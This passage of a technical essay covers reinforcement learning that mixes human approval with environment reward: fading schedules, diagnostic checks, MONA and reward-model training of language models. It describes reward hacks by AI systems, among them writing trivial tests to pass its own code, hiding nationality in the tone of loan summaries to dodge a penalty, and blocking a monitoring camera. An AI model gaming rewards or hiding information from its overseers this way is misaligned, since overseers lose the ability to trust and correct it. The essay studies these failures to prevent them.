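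Even so, Reacher agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones. R4 also still outperformed an earlier rating-based method, with a final return of 1,410 against 724 in Hopper. Kharyal and colleagues show that R4 can learn the right order despite random errors, as long as better clips receive higher ratings on average. This condition fails if a rater consistently prefers the worse of two behaviours.

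The participants worked from recordings, which they could replay or skip, so the study provides little evidence about the delays and hurried presses of live training. R4's agents also learned from the ratings alone, and the environment return was used only to score the agents.

Learning from a simulated trainer can be harder than learning from a person. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one method did much worse with scripted preferences than with human ones, while two others performed similarly with both. Simulation can therefore change which method performs best. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with a benchmark of simulated teachers that make several kinds of mistake, and scores methods on robustness as well as performance. It makes sense to use simulations to choose settings and find weaknesses, then test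 the finished learner with people.

### How many trainers, and which

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of learning from preferences, published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half tested their method on people other than the authors, and only 41 per cent of those that did included non-experts. Authors know how the algorithm responds to their feedback, so their results show what an expert trainer can achieve. This limitation applies to Knox and Stone's experiments on simultaneous learning, in which one author was the trainer and each condition had three runs. The newer studies only partly avoid it, since at least seven of the eight people in the R4 study had a background in computing.

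Extra runs cannot replace extra trainers. Suppose scores vary between trainers with a standard deviation of 10, and between runs with the same trainer by another 10. With m trainers and k runs each, the standard error of the average is

√(100/m + 100/(mk))

Three trainers with ten runs each give a standard error of 6.1, while thirty trainers with one run each give 2.6. Treating the first set as thirty independent results would give a standard error of about 2.6 and overstate the precision by a factor of more than two. Kharyal and colleagues trained five reward models for each person, which reduces the noise between runs, but the sample is still seven raters for Reacher and six for Hopper.

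Practice is another source of bias. Bignold and colleagues gave each person one session so that nobody became familiar with the task. If the same people train two kinds of agent, half should start with each kind. Otherwise, the kind trained second will benefit from more experienced trainers.

Researchers also have to set the significance threshold before they collect data. Bignold and colleagues, citing the small number of participants, used a threshold of 0.1146, which is also the p-value of one of their comparisons. The difference in accuracy between the two groups would pass any usual threshold, but the claim that people who gave directions found the agent more obedient depends on using 0.1146.

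### Symptoms and checks

When a combined learner performs worse than expected, its learning curve usually fits more than one explanation. The checks below require separate logs of environment reward and predicted approval, and saved copies of the agent from different points in training.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent circles for praise while its environment reward stays low | The learned values add up future approval | Divide the discounted reward from one lap of n steps by 1 − γⁿ, and compare it with the value of finishing |
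| Performance levels off near that of the feedback model alone | The influence is still too strong, or exploration ended too early | Count how often the agent departs from the model's top choice, then continue from a copy with a lower β and more exploration |
| Performance drops when the weight reaches zero | Q has not learned what the feedback model was supplying | Test earlier copies with β at zero |
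| Behaviour switches erratically between two policies | Control changes hands at every step, or the gaps in Q and βĤ nearly cancel | Log which part chose each action and the size of both gaps; try fixing control for a whole episode |
| Results match the environment-reward baseline | The weight is too small, the advice adds nothing, or there are too few runs | Count how many choices change when β is set to zero |
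| The agent unlearns bad advice very late | The weight fades too slowly, or approval remains in Q or the replay buffer | Set β to zero in a copy and see whether it recovers at once |

The third check is useful because good guidance can hide how little the agent knows. In the ten-cell corridor, a correct trainer's model makes an action-biasing agent's training curve perfect from the first episode, while SARSA is still passing the reward back one cell at a time. After two episodes, a frozen copy with β at zero needs about 74 moves on average, and it doesn't reach the minimum of ten until after ten episodes. A designer who watched only the training curve would see no reason to keep the guidance beyond the first episode. If the score with β at zero stops improving well short of the guided score, a slower fade is unlikely to help, and the designer needs to examine the learner itself. The check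 does not suit Q augmentation, where Q is meant to be incomplete without Ĥ.

When the results match the baseline, the designer can look for the cause by counting how many of the agent's choices change when β is set to zero. If 1 per cent change, the feedback model has had little influence, and the designer can raise its weight or slow the weight's decay. If 40 per cent change, more weight will probably not help. The trainer may be no better than the learner in those states, or good advice in one region may be offsetting bad advice in another, which a separate count for each region would reveal. The count should be made early in training, because a well-trained agent may agree with a good trainer everywhere.

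Satsangi and Behboudian warn that a fixed schedule can waste experience on bad advice, but a slow schedule is only one possible cause of late unlearning. As a similar test, the designer can set β to zero in a copy of the agent. If the copy immediately acts well, Q is sound and the designer can shorten the schedule. If the copy still follows the bad advice, a shorter schedule would have left the same errors in place, so the designer should look for approval in the learned values and the stored rewards, and check that the agent still explores enough to correct the errors.

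## When the environment reward does not say what is wanted

The previous sections took the environment reward as the definition of good behaviour. Policy invariance preserves whichever policies are optimal under that reward, even if the reward is mistaken. If the reward encourages the wrong behaviour and only the trainer notices, an agent whose approval signal fades to zero will end up behaving that way.

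### A trainer who is right about a reward that is wrong

Suppose a faulty sensor in the two-cell corridor registers the left-hand wall as a second goal. Moving left in cell 1 now ends the episode with a reward of 1.1, while the real goal still gives 1. The trainer understands the task, so in cell 1 Ĥ is 1 for moving right and −1 for moving left. The agent uses action biasing, with β starting at 1 and falling by 2 per cent after each episode, and it has already learned accurate action values through exploration.

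At first the agent compares 0.9 + 1 for moving right with 1.1 − 1 for moving left, and walks to the goal. After 114 episodes β drops below 0.1, and from then on the agent goes to the wall. As with the trainer who mistook the goal for a hazard, the schedule makes the environment reward decide the agent's actions, but here that reward is wrong. Scoring the agent by environment reward would make the switch look like an improvement.

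Reducing β more slowly only delays the agent's switch away from the real goal. If β stays above 0.1 permanently, the agent keeps going to the real goal, but any mistakes the trainer makes would also keep influencing it.

### Approval as the only source of foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a design in which the influence of approval never fades. They aim to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers would reject if they understood it. They focus mainly on hacks that take several steps, where the early steps earn little and only set up the later ones.

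An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses actions for their immediate reward plus everything it expects to earn afterwards. A MONA agent chooses

a = arg max [R(s, a) + approval(s, a)]

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer plays the trainer's part, and can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model. Later rewards and later approval do not count towards the current choice.

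Suppose the faulty wall gives a reward of 2 and the agent starts in cell 2. An ordinary agent turns back, because the discounted reward from the wall, 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, is more than the 1 for reaching the goal. Suppose an overseer also gives 1 for moving right and 0 for moving left. The MONA agent adds this approval to the immediate reward, which gives 1 + 1 = 2 for reaching the goal and 0 + 0 = 0 for turning back, so it goes to the goal. The overseer can give this feedback without knowing about the faulty sensor, simply because they see no point in turning back.

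If the MONA agent starts in cell 1, however, it compares 2 for the wall with 0 + 1 for moving right, and takes the wall. The short horizon doesn't help here because the hack needs only one step. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation, but argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent, and that designers should choose steps small enough to evaluate accurately.

### Three test environments

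In the first environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) solved short programming problems in two steps. It wrote test cases, then wrote code that was rewarded for passing them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for coverage. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests that were correct but trivial, and code that did little more than pass them. MONA received less of the measured reward, but its code did better on tests that neither method had trained on.

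The second environment used artificial loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The model first rewrote the application, with a penalty for referring to nationality, and then decided from the rewritten text alone. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and its decisions were more accurate than the permitted information allowed. Its score fell sharply when the researchers swapped only the nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about 70 per cent, and the swap did not change its score.

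The penalty may not be why the model encoded nationality in the tone. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still encoded nationality in the tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

Both methods received identical rewards in these two environments. The only difference was whether reward from the second step influenced the first.

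The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid based on a 2015 blog post by Stuart Armstrong. The researchers want the agent to push just one box into a hole. The reward is 1 for each box that goes in, minus 0.01 for each step, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The researchers took approval from the value function of a policy that pushes in only one box. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in just one box, as intended. Once the horizon was long enough for the agent to connect blocking the camera with the reward for the second box, it blocked the camera.

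The researchers also added random noise to the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, which narrowed the range of safe horizons. David Lindner, one of the researchers, put that range at roughly 5 to 15 steps in an interview with Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. He added that random noise is a fairly benign kind of error. A trainer who always mistakes the goal for a hazard would be a harder test.

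### What the overseer must not look at

Approval has to reflect how good an action seems in advance. If the overseer bases it on what happens afterwards, later environment reward influences the agent again through the approval. In the corridor with the wall that gives a reward of 2, suppose the overseer's approval for each move is the discounted reward the agent can earn after it. That is 1.8 for turning back in cell 2 and 0 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. The MONA agent adds this approval to the immediate reward, so it compares 0 + 1.8 for turning back with 1 + 0 for reaching the goal, and turns back as any other agent would.

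Farquhar and colleagues showed a less obvious version in the loan task. They scored each summary by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, and used the result as approval. The agent again learned to put nationality into the tone of the summary, because the frozen copy responded to it.

Filan raised an objection that Richard Ngo had made in 2020. An overseer who judges an action by imagining its consequences can be misled if they foresee only some of them. If they foresee that a business plan will make a large profit but not that the profit comes from fraud, they will approve of the first step. This problem does not arise if they foresee both the profit and the fraud, or neither. Lindner agreed that an overseer could foresee only the profit, for example if a prediction market supplies the approval, but thought this unlikely when a person does the judging.

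Filan also questioned the programming result. If the first step earned reward only for correct tests, trivial tests would score as well as thorough ones, and MONA would give the agent no incentive to write thorough ones. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests higher scores despite its instructions. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so this bias may partly explain the good result.

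### What the short horizon costs

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, since it doesn't try to maximise total reward. Where the reward correctly measures what is wanted, the MONA agent therefore performs worse. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. An overseer who could not see the move's value would not have approved of it. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, but recommended it for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

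Nobody has measured how much performance is lost on a realistic task. Filan suggested training a Go program on approval from a good amateur and seeing how far it could surpass that player. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write that the trade-off needs more empirical work. A commenter asked for tests on tasks that weren't chosen for their reward hacks. One of the researchers replied that the team had tried more realistic settings but struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models.

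*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is the most relevant later test for someone with a feedback model. It replaced the ideal approval with a learned one, the difference between the probabilities of intended and hacked behaviour predicted by two classifiers.

| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
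| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results the original team released, so they are not an independent replication. The agent in the third row seldom completes the task and so has few chances to hack it, which may be why it looks safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. The experiment therefore does not show whether a learned approval model stays safe once the agent becomes competent.

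### The same horizon for different reasons

TAMER also looks no further than the current action.

| Method | The agent maximises | Who looks ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TAMER | Ĥ(s, a) | the trainer |
| Action biasing | Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), with β fading | the trainer at first, then the agent |
| MONA | R(s, a) + approval(s, a) | the overseer, permanently |

TAMER's short horizon is based on the assumption that people's approval already takes the future into account. MONA's short horizon is meant to remove the agent's incentive to set up a later hack, so it applies to the environment reward as well. Farquhar and colleagues cite Knox and Stone's work on discounting human reward as complementary to theirs, and note that it was not about reward hacking.

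A designer could turn action biasing into MONA by replacing Q with the immediate reward and keeping β constant, but this would defeat most of the purpose of TAMER+RL. In the ten-cell corridor, the immediate reward is zero everywhere except next to the goal, so the agent would depend on the overseer for nearly every move and could never find a better route than the ones the overseer would approve.

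### Preference models and checkers in language-model training

Developers of language models face a similar choice on a much larger scale. One signal comes from a reward model, which resembles Ĥ and learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The other resembles a sparse environment reward and comes from a checker, a program that compares a final answer with the known solution or runs code against tests.

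The Chinese company DeepSeek combined the two in its reasoning model R1. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the reward in the second of two reinforcement learning stages as

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The reasoning reward, used for mathematics, code and logic, checks correctness and format. The general reward, used for other requests, adds a reward model's score to the format check. The language reward is the share of words in the intended language. The formula adds these rewards together, but DeepSeek used rules for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests, so the two signals mostly scored different prompts.

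This stage lasted 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. DeepSeek kept that period short because longer training on the reward model could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness model's score kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell. The paper does not compare 400 steps with other lengths. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, gives another reason for the order: preference rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

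DeepSeek also trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers compared by another of its language models rather than by people.

### Bounding the learned score

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combine the signals on the same problem. Their method, HERO, samples several answers and sorts them by whether they pass the checker. Within each of the two groups, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If u is the rescaled score, the reward is

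−b + 2bu for an answer that fails

1 − b + 2bu for an answer that passes

The width b was 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and 0.1 otherwise. (The method allows a different width for each group, but Tao and colleagues used equal ones.)

Suppose two answers pass, with reward-model scores of 2 and 6, and two fail, with scores of 1 and 9. If b is 0.05, the passing answers receive rewards of 0.95 and 1.05, and the failing ones receive −0.05 and 0.05. The failing answer with the highest reward-model score still ranks below both passing answers. This holds for any b below 0.5.

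The bound fixes the ranking, but the reward model's influence can still be large. If every answer fails, the checker alone gives them all 0 and the model learns nothing. HERO gives them rewards between −0.05 and 0.05. Its learning algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group, and DeepSeek's version also divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of −0.05 and 0.05 then become −1 and 1, as rewards of 0 and 1 would. Whenever the checker gives every answer the same reward, the reward model therefore determines the whole update, much as the feedback model determines the choice between two actions whose values are both zero, even when β is tiny.

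Tao and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 2,000 problems of each type. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model alone | Checker alone | HERO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
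| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |

In the setting of the first row, a plain weighted sum of the two signals reached 58.7 at the best of three weights, hardly better than the checker alone. How the signals were combined therefore mattered more than having both.

When the reward model was the only source of reward in these experiments, the average score it gave on hard-to-check problems rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. But accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75 per cent at step 50 to below 20 per cent at step 100, and then to almost zero. The reward-model scores in the table presumably come from before such a collapse.

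Checkers also make mistakes. On 750 answers to problems chosen because they are hard to check, one rule-based checker accepted only 10 per cent of the correct answers, and the best accepted 68 per cent. The reward model, at its most lenient setting, accepted 92 per cent of the correct answers but also 46 per cent of the wrong ones. HERO cannot fully correct a checker's error because it limits how far the reward model can move the score. At the narrower width, a correct answer that the checker rejects for its unusual format gets at most 0.05, and a wrong answer that passes gets at least 0.95. Methods that guarantee policy invariance also preserve errors in the signal they trust.

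*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the learned signal more influence. Each step of a task earns 1 or −1 for the final outcome, plus the average of three verdicts of 1 or −1 from a reward model. If all three verdicts contradict the outcome, the step earns 0, so the learned signal can cancel the outcome but not reverse it. The reward model is trained on how well its verdicts agree with this combined reward. The paper reports that the trained model's step-by-step scores worked better than outcome signals that rely on human labels. Because outcomes help to train the reward model, this result supports using a learned signal to add detail to the outcome more strongly than it supports letting that signal override the outcome.

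### How far the parallel with TAMER+RL goes

In both fields, a learned model of people's judgements supplies information where a more trusted signal provides none, and designers limit the model's influence with a schedule or a bound. But the systems fail in different ways. A TAMER+RL agent can go round in circles to collect approval, because its learned values add up approval over many moves. A language model in HERO's setting receives one reward for a whole answer, and it fails by finding, among a vast number of possible answers, ones that the reward model overrates.

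The order of training also differs. TAMER+RL starts with human approval, when the agent knows least, and gradually reduces the influence of that approval, whereas R1 added preference rewards last and kept them until training ended.

The larger difference is that the preferences are part of the objective. No program can check whether a reply is helpful or a poem is good, so fading the reward model to zero would leave nothing to learn from on such requests. DeepSeek also kept its language reward where a checker was available, because people find answers in one language easier to read. It did so even though, in a test on a smaller model, the reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. An agent that treated preferences only as guidance would eventually have gone back to mixing languages.

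### Which signal should have the last word

The case for the environment reward, or the checker, is that flattery does not affect it. The collapse that Tao and colleagues reported shows how quickly a learned score can stop tracking what it was meant to measure. A tired or mistaken trainer cannot be tested and replaced like a faulty sensor. If approval overrides the environment reward, the agent is also limited to plans that the overseer can appreciate.

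The case for approval is strongest where the agent can influence how its own performance is measured. The programming model wrote the tests that scored its code, and the Camera Dropbox agent could block the camera. In such tasks, the environment reward becomes less trustworthy as the agent gets better at optimising it, and an approval signal that fades is gone by the time the agent is good at exploiting that reward. In chess, the agent cannot alter the rules for winning, so permanent approval would mostly add the trainer's errors.

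Many tasks fall between these cases, and neither signal can show when it is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues could tell that ordinary reinforcement learning had gone wrong in the programming task because they had held-out tests that neither method trained on. In the corridor with the faulty sensor, the equivalent is to count how often the agent reaches the real goal. After episode 114, the agent would go from reaching it in every episode to almost never reaching it, while the environment reward went up.
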